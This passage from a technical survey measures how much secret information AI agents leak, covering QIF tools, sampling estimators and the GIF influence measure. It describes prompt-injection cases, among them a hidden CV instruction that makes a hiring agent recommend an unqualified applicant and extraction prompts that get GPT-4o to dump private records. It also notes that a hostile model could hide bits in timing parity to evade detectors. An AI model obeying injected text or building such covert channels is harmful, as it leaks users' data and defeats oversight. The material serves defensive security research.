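Biondi, Enescu and colleagues, in *Scalable Approximation of Quantitative Information Flow in Programs*, estimate the number of outputs directly. In their method, ApproxFlow, CBMC turns a C program into a logical formula and a tool called ApproxMC2 estimates how many outputs the formula allows. ApproxMC2 adds random constraints that divide the outputs into groups of roughly equal size, counts one group, and multiplies by the number of groups. It repeats this and takes the median. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a probability of failure δ, and the estimate then satisfies:

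```
true count / (1 + ε)  ≤  estimate  ≤  true count · (1 + ε)
with probability at least 1 − δ
```

Researchers call such an estimate "probably approximately correct". A large error in the count makes little difference in bits; with ε = 0.8, the true figure is at most 0.85 bits above the estimate, except with probability δ. ApproxMC2 also counts small sets exactly, up to about 72 outputs at this tolerance, so it would return the exact count of eight traces for the plan above.

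The guarantee applies to the formula, which may not match the program. ApproxFlow unrolls loops 32 times by default, so it can miss outputs that need more iterations. Its treatment of pointers, however, allows more values than the program does.

Biondi and colleagues used ApproxFlow to compute the leakage from Heartbleed, a serious bug in OpenSSL, which earlier QIF tools could not do. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) reports that exact counters may still fail even on trivial examples. Approximate counters can also have faults. Biondi and colleagues found mistakes in the theory behind an earlier one, so a numerical guarantee depends on the correctness of the mathematics and software that produced it.

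### Exact Shannon leakage

The obvious way to compute Shannon leakage is to make a separate count for each possible output, which can take 2^m counts for an m-bit output. Golia, Juba and Meel's *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator* (2022) describes a tool, EntropyEstimation, that samples outputs instead and gives a probably approximately correct result.

PSE gives an exact result without going through the outputs one by one. Whenever the formula divides into parts that share no variables, PSE adds up the entropies of the parts. The eight-trace plan divides this way. Its code can be written as four binary digits. The code is at least 12 when the first two digits are both 1, and the last two digits give the remainder. The search therefore contributes 0.81 bits and the page requests contribute 2 bits, for the same total of 2.81 bits as before.

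In tests by Lai and colleagues with a time limit of 50 minutes per formula, PSE solved 332 of 459 formulas, compared with 276 for EntropyEstimation and 18 for earlier exact methods. One formula came from a Linux bug that Heusser and Malacaria had shown to leak at least 6 bits. PSE calculated in 0.72 seconds that the bug leaked 32 bits, which shows that a lower bound can be far below the actual leakage.

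PSE starts from a finished formula, and Lai and colleagues describe building one from a complex program as a separate obstacle. The number of variables is a poor predictor of PSE's running time, which depends heavily on how closely the variables are connected. PSE solved one formula with 1,447 output variables in 0.18 seconds but took 233 seconds to solve another with 773.

### Random programs and caches

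QUAIL measures Shannon leakage in programs written in a simple language, including ones that make random choices. Biondi and others later developed a hybrid method that analyses some parts of a program precisely and uses sampling for the rest. Blackwell and colleagues note that its tests covered only six constructed programs of 10 to 33 lines, which they consider too small to represent real-world use. Many agent plans are no longer than that, so the limitation may matter less for agents than for an operating system.

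CacheAudit bounds a different kind of leak, through the processor's cache. It takes a compiled program and a description of the cache, and finds a set that includes every cache state, or every sequence of fast and slow memory accesses, that an attacker might observe. The size of this set gives an upper bound on the leakage. CacheAudit has been used to prove the security of encryption and sorting programs that had countermeasures against cache attacks. This kind of analysis could cover an attacker on the same machine as the agent, which counting tool calls can't do, but it would have to examine the compiled interpreter and tools as well as the plan.

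These tools offer different kinds of assurance:

| Method | Kind of result | How the true leakage could be higher |
|---|---|---|
| Heusser and Malacaria's check, when it fails | Lower bound | The program may have more outputs than the limit tested |
| The same check, when it passes with every loop fully unrolled | Upper bound | The model of the program's surroundings may be wrong |
| ApproxFlow | Probably approximately correct count | The estimate may be low, or the formula may omit long loops |
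| PSE | Exact value for a formula | The formula may omit behaviour, or some secrets may be likelier than others |
| CacheAudit | Upper bound | The real processor may differ from the model |
| Testing with Blackwell and colleagues' NIFuzz | Lower bound, plus estimates | Untested inputs may produce new outputs |

NIFuzz handled programs of up to 278,000 lines because it only runs them and doesn't have to analyse every path. A lower bound on leakage can show that a plan exceeds its budget, but not that the plan stays within it.

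### Why a limit is harder to check than noninterference

A checker can disprove noninterference with two runs, because it needs only two codes with different traces. Yasuoka and Terauchi proved in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) that no fixed number of runs is enough for every limit on leakage. Disproving a min-capacity limit of q bits takes ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 runs, which is nine for 3 bits, 1,025 for 10 bits and over a million for 20 bits. Making a copy of the program for each run is therefore practical only for small limits.

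For Shannon leakage, no number of runs is enough even if the limit is fixed. Nine runs with nine different traces prove that a plan's min-capacity is above 3 bits, whatever the plan does with other secrets, but its Shannon leakage could still be close to zero. Suppose the secret has a million equally likely values, and the values not used in those runs all produce the same one of the nine traces. The plan then leaks less than a thousandth of a bit on average.

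Yasuoka and Terauchi also compared how much computation the two problems need for programs without loops whose variables are all true or false. Checking noninterference is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as confirming that no input breaks a rule, which solvers often do quickly in practice. Checking a leakage limit is PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all inputs meet a condition. This seems to require counting, and researchers believe it is strictly harder than checking noninterference. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) showed that checking min-entropy leakage is only coNP-complete if the limit is fixed in advance and all secrets are equally likely. They left the corresponding question for Shannon leakage open.

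These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. Small secrets are still manageable, since a computer can simulate a plan for all sixteen locker codes or all 10,000 four-digit PINs. The difficulty becomes serious when the secret is an email or a document. Analysts can then use statistical checks, which give a level of confidence rather than a proof. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) develops such checks for cases where exact methods are infeasible.

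Another option is to compare a new plan with one that people have already accepted. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, proved that checking whether one program leaks no more than another under every prior is only about as hard as checking noninterference. For plans without public inputs, the test is:

```
whenever the accepted plan gives two secrets the same trace,
the new plan must also give them the same trace
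```

The clinic search on its own passes this test against the eight-trace plan, so anyone who accepts the longer plan can accept the shorter one without calculating any bits. The clinic search and the plan that fetches one hall's opening hours both leak at most 1 bit, but they can't be compared in this way because each separates codes that the other doesn't. The opening-hours plan separates codes 7 and 8, and the clinic search separates 11 and 12.

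### What CaMeLoT verifies

CaMeLoT already analyses CaMeL's plans before any tool runs, but it checks for different problems. It converts a plan into a finite-state model, which records each point in the plan and the steps that could follow. It then checks the model against rules about the order of events and the origin of data, such as:

```
AG( call_send_direct_message  →  recipient_trusted )
```

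"AG" means the rule must hold at every point on every path. This rule forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner model a description of that path and asks it to repair the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues expressed 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools in this way. Most of the other six depend on information available only during the run. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that are hard to express in CaMeL, which checks each call separately. In a test with seven unsafe plans for security staff, including one that disconnected a computer without human approval, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the test's rules to be difficult for CaMeL.

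None of this gives an upper bound on leakage, because these rules apply to one path at a time, whereas a leak is a difference between the paths a plan takes for different secrets. Each of the eight traces could satisfy every rule while the traces together reveal 3 bits.

The model also leaves out the conditions on branches and loops. It treats `if code >= 12` as a choice that could go either way, just as it would treat a branch on the weather, so it doesn't record which choices depend on the locker code. It lets loops run any number of times, so counting its traces would give no finite upper bound on the leak. Nikolaou and colleagues leave confidentiality to CaMeL's runtime checks, because the permitted readers of a value may not be known before the run.

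CaMeLoT's model would still be a useful starting point for a leakage analysis because it is designed to include every path the plan could take. An analyst would have to restore the conditions, put limits on the loops, and mark which values are secret. A rule can also prevent a leak without measuring it. For example, CaMeLoT could reject any plan that contacts an outside website after reading the locker code, though it would also reject some harmless plans.

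### Assumptions from outside the plan

The 3-bit limit assumes that `fetch_page` sends one request each time and that no step fails. If the tool sometimes crashed for certain codes, there could be more than eight traces. Heusser and Malacaria had a similar problem with library functions, because CBMC treats a function without source code as able to return anything. They had to write models that reproduced the behaviour of common functions. Many of an agent's tools, however, are remote services whose code the analyst can't inspect.

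Allowing a tool to return anything is safe, but it can make the upper bound too high. Suppose a plan fetches a public page and then makes a request that depends on the page's contents. If each copy of the plan receives a different page, the model checker will count the resulting differences between their requests as leaks. The copies should therefore all receive the same page, as long as its contents don't depend on the secret. The model checker can then look for the page that causes the most leakage.

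The quarantined model needs a similar assumption. An analyst can assume that it may return any value of the required type, so the limit depends on the number of possible answers, as with typed answers in FIDES. In *SPA*, the answer format may include a notice of failure, so a yes-or-no question can have three possible answers. For free text, a useful limit would require bounds on the model's behaviour.

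The proof also has to specify what the attacker can observe. If the attacker can distinguish ten different durations for each of the eight traces, there are 80 possible observations and the limit rises to 6.3 bits. Since the code has only 4 bits, this limit would not rule out a leak of the entire code. The operator would have to control the timing separately.

### Tools that analyse agents

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of using a QIF tool on an agent's plan. Static analysis of agents is an active field but has concentrated on other questions. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists tools that check workflow structure, permissions, the effects of the agent's tools and the exposure of private data, and adds a method for finding loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which traces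 how information reaches security-sensitive operations in an agent program. Such tools can show that a secret influences a request, but not how many secrets lead to the same request.

For short plans, the counting should be easy, since PSE handles formulas with hundreds of variables. Someone would have to translate CaMeL's restricted Python into a formula, which looks manageable for plans with a few branches and bounded loops. Modelling the tools would probably take more work, and an operator would have to update those models whenever a tool changed.

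## Estimating leakage from samples

An analyst who can't model an agent's tools or its language model can still estimate leakage by running the agent and watching what it does. Cock and colleagues measured seL4's timing channels this way. The estimate is less certain than a limit proved from the program itself, but the method works even for an agent that picks each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

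Suppose the analyst wants to know how much such an agent reveals about the locker code to a website:

1. Draw a code at random, put it in the private store, and give the agent its task.
2. Record everything the website's operator would see, such as the pages requested and the delays between requests.
3. Clear the agent's memory and caches, then repeat until there are 1,600 runs.
4. Use 1,200 of the runs to estimate the channel, by counting how often each code led to each observation.
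5. Use that table to guess the code in the other 400 runs, and count the correct guesses.

Suppose 50 of the 400 guesses (12.5%) are correct. Blind guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time, so the estimated min-entropy leakage is log2(12.5/6.25), or 1 bit. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 9.6% to 16.1%, which corresponds to 0.62 to 1.37 bits of leakage.

This interval accounts for chance variation in the 400 test runs, but not for an attacker who makes better use of the same observations. The lower end is therefore good evidence that the agent leaks at least 0.62 bits, but the actual leak could be larger than the upper end.

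### Why an empty channel looks leaky

If the analyst used the same runs to fill in the table and to calculate the leakage, chance patterns would count as leaks. Suppose the agent ignores the code and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to search the web, so the true leakage is zero. An analyst who runs each of the sixteen codes once will record either "search" or "no search" for each code, and these results will look like those of a deterministic plan with two outcomes. The calculation then gives 1 bit of min-entropy leakage, unless all sixteen tosses agree.

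More runs reduce the error, but much faster for one measure than for the other:

| Runs per code | Total runs | Average Shannon estimate | Average min-entropy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.95 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 160 | 0.07 bits | 0.62 bits |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.007 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.0007 bits | 0.08 bits |

Min-entropy leakage depends on the largest entry in each column of the table, and the largest of sixteen noisy estimates is usually too high. Running ten times as many trials reduces this error only by a factor of about three.

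For Shannon leakage, a standard correction subtracts the amount that an empty channel would show on average. With s secrets, o possible observations and N runs, that amount is approximately:

```
(s − 1) · (o − 1) / (2 · N · ln 2)   bits
```

The approximation fails when most observations have occurred only once or twice. In a permutation test, which needs no formula, the analyst shuffles the codes among the recorded runs to destroy any real connection between code and observation, then recalculates the leakage. A thousand shuffles show the range of values that chance alone produces. If the original figure is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, there is evidence of a leak. If it isn't, the agent may be safe, or there may be too few runs to tell.

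### Four kinds of tool

The tools for this work need different things from the analyst:

| Tool | What the analyst supplies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| leakiEst (2013) and LeakWatch (2014) | Pairs of secrets and observations for leakiEst, a Java program for LeakWatch | Each combination of secret and observation comes up often enough to count |
| F-BLEAU (2019) | Pairs of secrets and observations, and a measure of distance between observations | The system stays the same from run to run |
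| NIFuzz (2025) | A program, with its input divided into public and secret parts | The program is deterministic, and all inputs are equally likely |
| SVHYPER (2026) | A simulator, a formula for the quantity of interest, a tolerance and a confidence level | Runs are independent, and the highest values thin out in a regular way |

leakiEst and LeakWatch estimate the channel by counting. Cherubin and colleagues point out that LeakWatch needs far more runs than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of observations. For sixteen codes and eight traces that product is only 128, but for a four-digit PIN it is 80,000. Counting also can't handle exact times, because the same delay almost never occurs twice. leakiEst can test such data for a leak, using a resampled "no leakage" comparison much like a permutation test.

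F-BLEAU measures how well a classifier can guess the secret from observations it hasn't seen before. Its nearest-neighbour classifier finds the most similar observation in the training runs and guesses the secret that produced it. Another classifier takes a vote among several similar observations. Both can therefore use a delay of 412 milliseconds to guess the secret even if the training runs contain only 410 and 415. In one artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples for an accurate estimate, while the nearest-neighbour method needed 333.

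### F-BLEAU against leakiEst

Cherubin and colleagues compared the two tools on records of where people in San Francisco had checked in with a location app. Privacy software had hidden each person's position, one of 400 grid squares, by reporting another position chosen partly at random. The true leakage was known in each case. The figures below are min-entropy leakage in bits, estimated from 100,000 examples:

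| Privacy method | leakiEst | F-BLEAU | True leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric noise, strongest setting | 2.585 | 1.862 | 1.988 |
| Geometric noise, weakest setting | 3.105 | 2.983 | 2.996 |
| A method that reported only 19 different positions | 1.481 | 1.479 | 1.501 |

The geometric method could report any of 115,600 positions, so most of them came up rarely or never. leakiEst's estimate was too high for the same reason that the coin toss seemed to leak, although the tool warned that the sample was too small. F-BLEAU's estimate was too low, because an imperfect classifier misses some of the information in the observations. With only 19 reported positions, both tools gave good estimates.

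Their other comparison used European electronic passports. An attacker who replayed an old message could recognise a passport by its response time, and researchers had proposed padding the response times to prevent this. leakiEst found evidence of a leak in two of four sets of padded timings. In the other two, F-BLEAU's classifier recognised the passport 51% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cherubin and colleagues take this as proof that an attack exists.

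That seems too strong for the 51% figure. There were only about 1,000 examples, and even if all of them had been used for testing, a useless classifier would score at least 51% about a quarter of the time. The 54% figure is more convincing. Confidence intervals would have made this difference clear, but F-BLEAU doesn't provide them.

### No guaranteed rate of convergence

Given enough runs, both counting and F-BLEAU's voting method approach the right answer on any system with a finite number of observations. The number of runs needed depends on the system. Cherubin and colleagues draw on the "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning. Under this theorem, all methods, including random guessing, predict equally well on observations that did not appear in training, when averaged over all possible systems. So for any two estimators, each converges faster than the other on some system.

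F-BLEAU's nearest-neighbour methods do badly on a system designed to defeat them. One secret produces only even numbers and the other only odd numbers, so the closest neighbours of an unseen output always belong to the wrong secret. Counting needed 22,908 examples and the single-neighbour method 29,863. The voting method needed 62,325 and for a while did worse than random guessing.

An agent is unlikely to behave this way by accident, but a hostile model in TACIT could hide a bit in whether a delay lasts an odd or even number of milliseconds.

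Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several estimators and using whichever converges fastest, which F-BLEAU does automatically. An analyst who picks the most successful of several classifiers should test it on fresh runs, since its score may be partly due to luck. An estimate that has stopped changing may not have converged, because the next thousand runs could contain something new.

### Searching for leaks with NIFuzz

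Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and observing its behavior. NIFuzz keeps the public input fixed, changes the secret, and checks for a change in the output. When it finds one, it tries more secrets with the same public input and counts the distinct outputs. The logarithm of that count is a lower bound on min-capacity.

Blackwell and colleagues tested NIFuzz on 14 programs with known leaks, in ten 12-hour runs each. NIFuzz found each leak in at least some runs, but its lower bounds were often far too low. For a program that leaked 320 bits, the best run found 738,645 different outputs, which gives a lower bound of 19.5 bits. Counting outputs could never get close to the true figure, because a 320-bit leak has 2^320 possible outputs. For a password program that leaked 16 bits, the typical result was 5.02 bits, because revealing the full leak required an input with more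 than 65,536 separate guesses.

NIFuzz also estimates large leaks by flipping bits of the secret and checking which bits of the output flip too. For Heartbleed, this gave an estimate of 443,960 bits in the typical run, compared with a true figure of about 524,000. In at least one run, the lower bound for Heartbleed was zero.

Assuming determinism is a bigger obstacle for agents. If a language model words its request differently each time, NIFuzz would treat the difference as an effect of the secret. An analyst could avoid this by fixing the model's random choices, where the provider allows it, or by replaying recorded replies.

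### A guarantee with a tolerance

SVHYPER is the tool that Ahmadian and Torfah built for their statistical checks. As with ApproxFlow, the analyst chooses a tolerance ε and a probability of failure δ, but here ε limits the difference from the true value rather than the ratio. For a simple average of results between 0 and 1, a classic inequality gives the number of runs:

```
N  ≥  ln(2/δ) / (2 · ε²)
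```

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this is 4,612 runs for any system. Measures that involve a maximum, such as the success rate of an attacker's best guess, need a separate method. One such method, SVHYPER, fits a curve to the highest values seen so far and extrapolates to the largest possible value. The fit is accurate only for large samples, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than the formula implies.

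In one experiment, users chose passwords from 10,000 combinations, some much more popular than others. SVHYPER estimated that an attacker's best single guess would succeed 18.8% of the time; the true figure was 18.5%. The estimate took 17 million samples and 142 seconds.

A tolerance of 0.02 is small compared with 18.5% but large compared with the chance of guessing most secrets. If an attacker's chance of guessing a locker code appears to stay at 6.25%, the true chance could have risen to 8.25%, a leak of 0.40 bits. For a four-digit PIN, the chance could have risen from 0.01% to 2.01%, a leak of 7.7 of the PIN's 13.3 bits. The analyst has to set the tolerance well below the attacker's initial chance, and halving the tolerance quadruples the number of runs needed.

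SVHYPER can also miss a leak completely. Ahmadian and Torfah tested whether an address that one chip sends to another affects the signal on the wire between them. The address affects the signal by design, and an exhaustive checker detected this. SVHYPER reported no effect after 90,000 samples because its method doesn't account for events rarer than the tolerance, which was 5% in that test.

### A leak that fires once in a million runs

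Suppose an agent normally makes the same requests for every locker code. On one web page in a million, an unusual layout makes it fetch the notices once for each unit of the code, which reveals all 4 bits. An analyst who tests the agent on 100,000 random pages will probably see nothing:

```
chance of missing the leak  =  (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000  ≈  0.905
```

The analyst would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the leak even once. After 100,000 runs without a leak, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one page in 33,000 triggers a leak.

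If nobody can influence which pages the agent reads, missing this leak may not matter much, because the average Shannon leakage is only 0.000004 bits per run. But an attacker who runs the website can use the unusual layout on every page, so that every run leaks 4 bits. The attacker can look for the layout in advance by experimenting on another copy of the agent.

Blackwell and colleagues average the leakage over all public inputs for an attacker who only observes, but look for the input that leaks most for an attacker who controls the public input. One of their test programs leaks 0.0000266 bits on average, but it has two possible outputs for a tenth of its public inputs, so its min-capacity is 1 bit. NIFuzz also keeps any unusual outputs its search finds, including some that random sampling would almost never reach.

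An agent's measured leakage can depend heavily on whether the test input is hostile. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow in which a tool returned private records and the agent could repeat them to the user. OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked something in every trial when the prompts were designed to extract the records, but in only 2% of trials when the extraction instructions were removed. Testing only ordinary requests would have made the workflow look nearly safe.

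Hostile tests can miss leaks too. In a document-search task, the main attack prompts never got GPT-4o to reveal all the private material it had retrieved, but a cruder request to dump everything succeeded in 92% of trials. The failure of one attack is therefore weak evidence that others would fail.

### What makes agents harder to sample

SVHYPER took 17 million samples in a little over two minutes because it was running a small simulation. If an agent takes a minute per task, 1,600 runs take just over a day on one machine, 100,000 take 69 days, and 17 million take 32 years. Running many copies at once saves time but not money. Replacing the tools with recorded or simulated ones is cheaper, and it works as long as the analyst doesn't need to measure the tools' delays.

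The model may also change during the test. Huang and colleagues list unannounced updates by model providers as a source of variation they couldn't remove. If an analyst tests codes 0 to 7 on Monday and 8 to 15 on Tuesday, and the provider makes the model faster overnight, the timings will seem to reveal one bit of the code. Testing the codes in random order prevents this mistake, but the result still describes a mixture of two models.

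A model's output is partly random, so each code needs more than one run, even if the rest of the agent is deterministic. If an attacker can read the agent's messages and no two are identical, each message will be counted under exactly one code, and the estimated leak will be 4 bits even if the messages are unrelated to the code. A permutation test would show that this estimate is not evidence of a leak, since every shuffle also gives 4 bits. But the test would give the same result if every message did reveal the code, each in different words.

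The analyst therefore has to reduce each message to something simpler, such as its length, its topic, or another model's guess at the secret. Simplifying can only discard information, so the full message leaks at least as much as the estimate for the simplified version, apart from sampling error.

### Exact and semantic scoring

Most tests of agents check only whether the text contains an exact copy of the secret. Huang and colleagues measured how much this misses. Their evaluation method, CIPL, covers two agents with stored memories, a document-search system, and the tool workflow. They ran each with five models, using 30 attack prompts and five random seeds, and counted how often the output contained private items that the system had selected.

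In every trial, both memory agents revealed everything they had retrieved, as measured by exact matching. The document-search system leaked something in 80% to 98% of trials but revealed everything in at most 21%. The tool workflow leaked something in 27% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and on where the attacker could read the data.

They then labelled 200 of the outputs by hand, according to whether an attacker could recover useful private information:

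| | Semantic scoring: leak | Semantic scoring: no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching: leak | 88 | 0 |
| Exact matching: no leak | 12 | 100 |

Exact matching missed 12 of the 100 outputs that leaked. In one, the agent gave only the phrase that authorises a wire transfer, which was the part an attacker would want. The rule only matched the whole sentence from the document, so this output was not counted as a leak.

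If the 200 outputs were a random sample, the true share of missed leaks is probably between 7% and 20%. It may be higher for agents that usually paraphrase what they read, and the sample was too small to compare systems. Semantic scoring still covers only what the text discloses. A person reading the output would not notice a secret encoded in the number of tool calls or the delays between them.

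CIPL's percentages also can't be converted directly into bits, because they don't account for how well an attacker could have guessed each item beforehand. For example, a leaked yes-or-no answer and a leaked passphrase each count as one item.

### What a report must disclose

An estimate such as "1 bit" means little without the conditions behind it. A report should state:

- **The prior**, because the same observation can leak information under one prior and none under another, as with the hint about the clinic.
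- **The observer**, since someone who runs a gateway may learn more than someone who runs only the website. The report should also say whether the observer could choose the agent's inputs and, if so, which attacks the analyst tried.
- **The number of runs**, both in total and for each secret, and whether the analyst kept some of them back for testing.
- **The model version** and the dates of the test, along with the settings that control the model's randomness.
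- **The interval**, with the method used to calculate it.

A standard deviation across repeated tests cannot replace a confidence interval. Huang and colleagues report standard deviations across five seeds. When the extraction instructions were removed, the DeepSeek model leaked nothing through the tool workflow in 150 trials, so the published leak rate is zero with a standard deviation of zero. If the trials were independent, a true leak rate of up to 2% would still be consistent with that result.

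## The language model as part of the channel

An analyst can trace which inputs an ordinary program used to compute a value, but can't do this for a language model, because any token the model reads may affect any token it writes. Suppose a model has read the locker code, 13, and a page of building notices, and then requests a web search for "opticians near the clinic". The model may have included the clinic because of the code or because the notices mentioned it, and an analyst can't tell which from the search.

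The only labelling rule certain to be safe here is to give the search the labels of everything the model had read. A tracker that looked for the digits "13" would miss a reply saying that the locker is one past a dozen, and even a tracker that recognised paraphrases would miss the search, which doesn't contain the code in any form. Garby and colleagues point out that tracking data without tracking control protects least where data and control are interchangeable. In a language model they usually are, since the same sentence can be a fact to repeat or a reason to act.

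### Labelling everything, or keeping secrets out

In the basic agent loop that Costa and colleagues analyse, each reply takes on the labels of the whole conversation. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that applies a similar rule to commands. The shell combines the labels of every file a command reads and every site it contacts and attaches the result to the command's output. It stores these labels with the files, so they carry over to later sessions.

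This rule is usually right for a single call to a model. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied calls that open-source programs make to language models and found that only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. In agents, however, the rule's errors accumulate because each reply joins the conversation and passes its labels on to the next. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem.

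TACIT's wrapper and FIDES's variables avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the planner model's context. If the planner model never receives the locker code, its replies can't depend on the code, except through something else it received, such as an error message. We can establish this without looking inside the model. Keeping secrets out of the context doesn't seem to make agents much less useful. In tests by Odersky and colleagues, agents using the wrapper completed 99.2% of their tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90.0% with MiniMax M2.5, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% without it.

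If a task requires a decision based on the secret, FIDES can fall back on a yes-or-no answer from its quarantined model. That answer carries at most 1 bit of information for any model and any prompt, even if an injected instruction controls the quarantined model.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propose a compromise in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*: pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the reply. In more than 85% of the cases they tested with an agent, this improved on asking a model to predict the right label. Costa and colleagues describe the system as finding the influential messages and then generating the reply again from those alone.

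Regenerating the reply matters a lot because the model produces the new reply without the dropped messages in its input. But the choice of which messages to drop may still depend on their contents. If the system decides whether to keep or drop each of n messages, those decisions can reveal up to n bits.

### How GIF measures influence

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with "soft" ones that record how much information an output carries about each input. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this, called Geometric Information Flow.

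A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. GIF measures the influence of a span of text, such as one sentence in an email, by what would happen if a little random noise were added to the span's embeddings while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The noise, u, is Gaussian, with variance τ in every direction.

The noise changes the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes a score for each possible next token. These scores determine the next-token probabilities, p. Three matrices describe the effect of a small change:

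- J gives the change in the hidden state for each small change in the span.
- W turns the hidden state into token scores.
- F = diag(p) − ppᵀ gives the sensitivity of the probabilities to a change in the scores.

Together they give the shift in the next-token distribution, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

```
M      =  Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
shift  ≈  ½ · uᵀ M u
```

Štorek and colleagues define the flow from the span as the mutual information between the noise and the next token. Calculating it exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise. They replace the model with a simpler channel that multiplies u by a fixed matrix and adds standard Gaussian noise. They choose the matrix so that a small u causes the same shift as in the real model. The mutual information of this channel has an exact formula:

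```
GIF score  =  ½ · log2 det(I + τM)
           =  ½ · sum over i of  log2(1 + τ·λi)
```

The eigenvalues λi of M measure the output's sensitivity to noise in separate directions. A direction with τλ = 3 adds 1 bit to the score, and one with τλ = 0.01 adds 0.007 bits.

Building M would take thousands of passes through a large model, so the software estimates the sum of M's eigenvalues by sending a few random vectors through the model and back. This sum is an upper limit on the score, and the two are nearly equal when τ is small.

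In the paper's main example, an agent screens applicants for a job that requires at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One CV lists two years of JavaScript and contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys. GIF correctly identifies the hidden instruction as the main influence, attributing 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to it, 27 bits to the hiring criteria and 16 bits to the remaining text.

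### What the Lean proof covers

Štorek and colleagues used Lean to check a proof that the score doesn't understate the flow when the noise is very small:

```
I(noise; next token)  ≤  ½ · log2 det(I + τM)  +  o(τ)      as τ → 0
```

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof first measures the shift from the original next-token distribution rather than from the average over all noise, which can only increase the total. It then averages ½·uᵀMu over the noise and shows that the result differs from the GIF score only by terms of order τ².

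The theorem covers one span in one prompt and only the next token. It assumes that the hidden state responds almost linearly to small changes, with an error of at most a constant times the square of the change. Štorek and colleagues also assume the accuracy of the random-vector estimate, taking it from earlier work rather than proving it in Lean. They state that the proof "is not a verification of any deployed model".

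The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't bound the flow for noise of any particular size. A toy example from Xu and colleagues shows that the GIF score can be far below the true mutual information. In the example, a model chooses between "west", with a score of 20u, and "east", with a score of 0, and u is 1 in the actual prompt. The model is almost certain to answer "west", and M is only 0.0000008. With noise of variance 1, the GIF score is 0.0000006 bits. But noise that large makes u negative 16% of the time, which changes the answer to "east", so the true mutual information is about 0.57 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a variance of 1 is too large for it to apply.

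### GIF as a detector

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on runs by six open-weight models. The runs came from AgentDojo, a similar benchmark called MSB, and AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents disclose private information. For each tool call, GIF ranked the earlier tokens by their influence. The researchers then checked what share of the top-ranked tokens came from text the benchmark marked as injected or private, and whether this share was higher in runs that broke the rules.

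The table shows how well this separated the two kinds of run, using the top 50 tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RTBAS estimates influence from the model's attention weights, and the simple gradient method measures only the effect on the token the model chose.

| Benchmark | GIF | Simple gradient | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
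| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

GIF is clearly a better detector than attention weights but only slightly better than the simple gradient, so most of its success probably comes from using gradients at all. It was weakest on AgentDAM, the only one of the three benchmarks that tests for leaks of private information. GIF also scored 11.2% higher on average than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at picking out the relevant tokens, for about a ninth of the cost.

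These tests require knowing in advance which text is injected or private. In a more realistic test, a language model judged each action after seeing only the one to three most influential spans. It did about as well as, or better than, when it read the whole run. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing it a single span instead of the whole run cut the number of tokens by 63% to 73%.

One model can compute the scores for an agent that ran on another. Štorek and colleagues used Qwen3 0.6B to analyse runs by Qwen3 32B and by GPT OSS 120B, which is 200 times larger than the small model. The F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. GIF can therefore be used with models whose internals are private. But this result shows only that the small model finds the same suspicious text. The theorem about the small model doesn't give a bound on the flow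 through the large one.

The estimated scores also preserve rankings much better than amounts. On 150 tokens whose exact scores the researchers calculated, the most careful estimate had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those scores, but its amounts were off by 36% overall. Štorek and colleagues use the rankings for detection because scores from different methods aren't on a common scale.

### Why 82 bits of influence are not 82 bits of a secret

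In the earlier calculations, the unknown quantity was the secret, such as a code drawn from sixteen possible values. In GIF, it is the noise added to the embeddings. The noise can take infinitely many values, and almost none of them turn the span into other text. A GIF score for the locker code could therefore exceed the 4 bits the code contains. In the hiring example, the 82 bits measure how much the hidden instruction controls the output. The recommendation can't reveal any of the instruction to the attacker, who wrote it.

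The score also depends on the chosen amount of noise. Quadrupling τ almost quadruples a weak direction's contribution and adds almost 1 bit to a strong direction's. The score has no upper limit, but a single token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most 17.2 bits.

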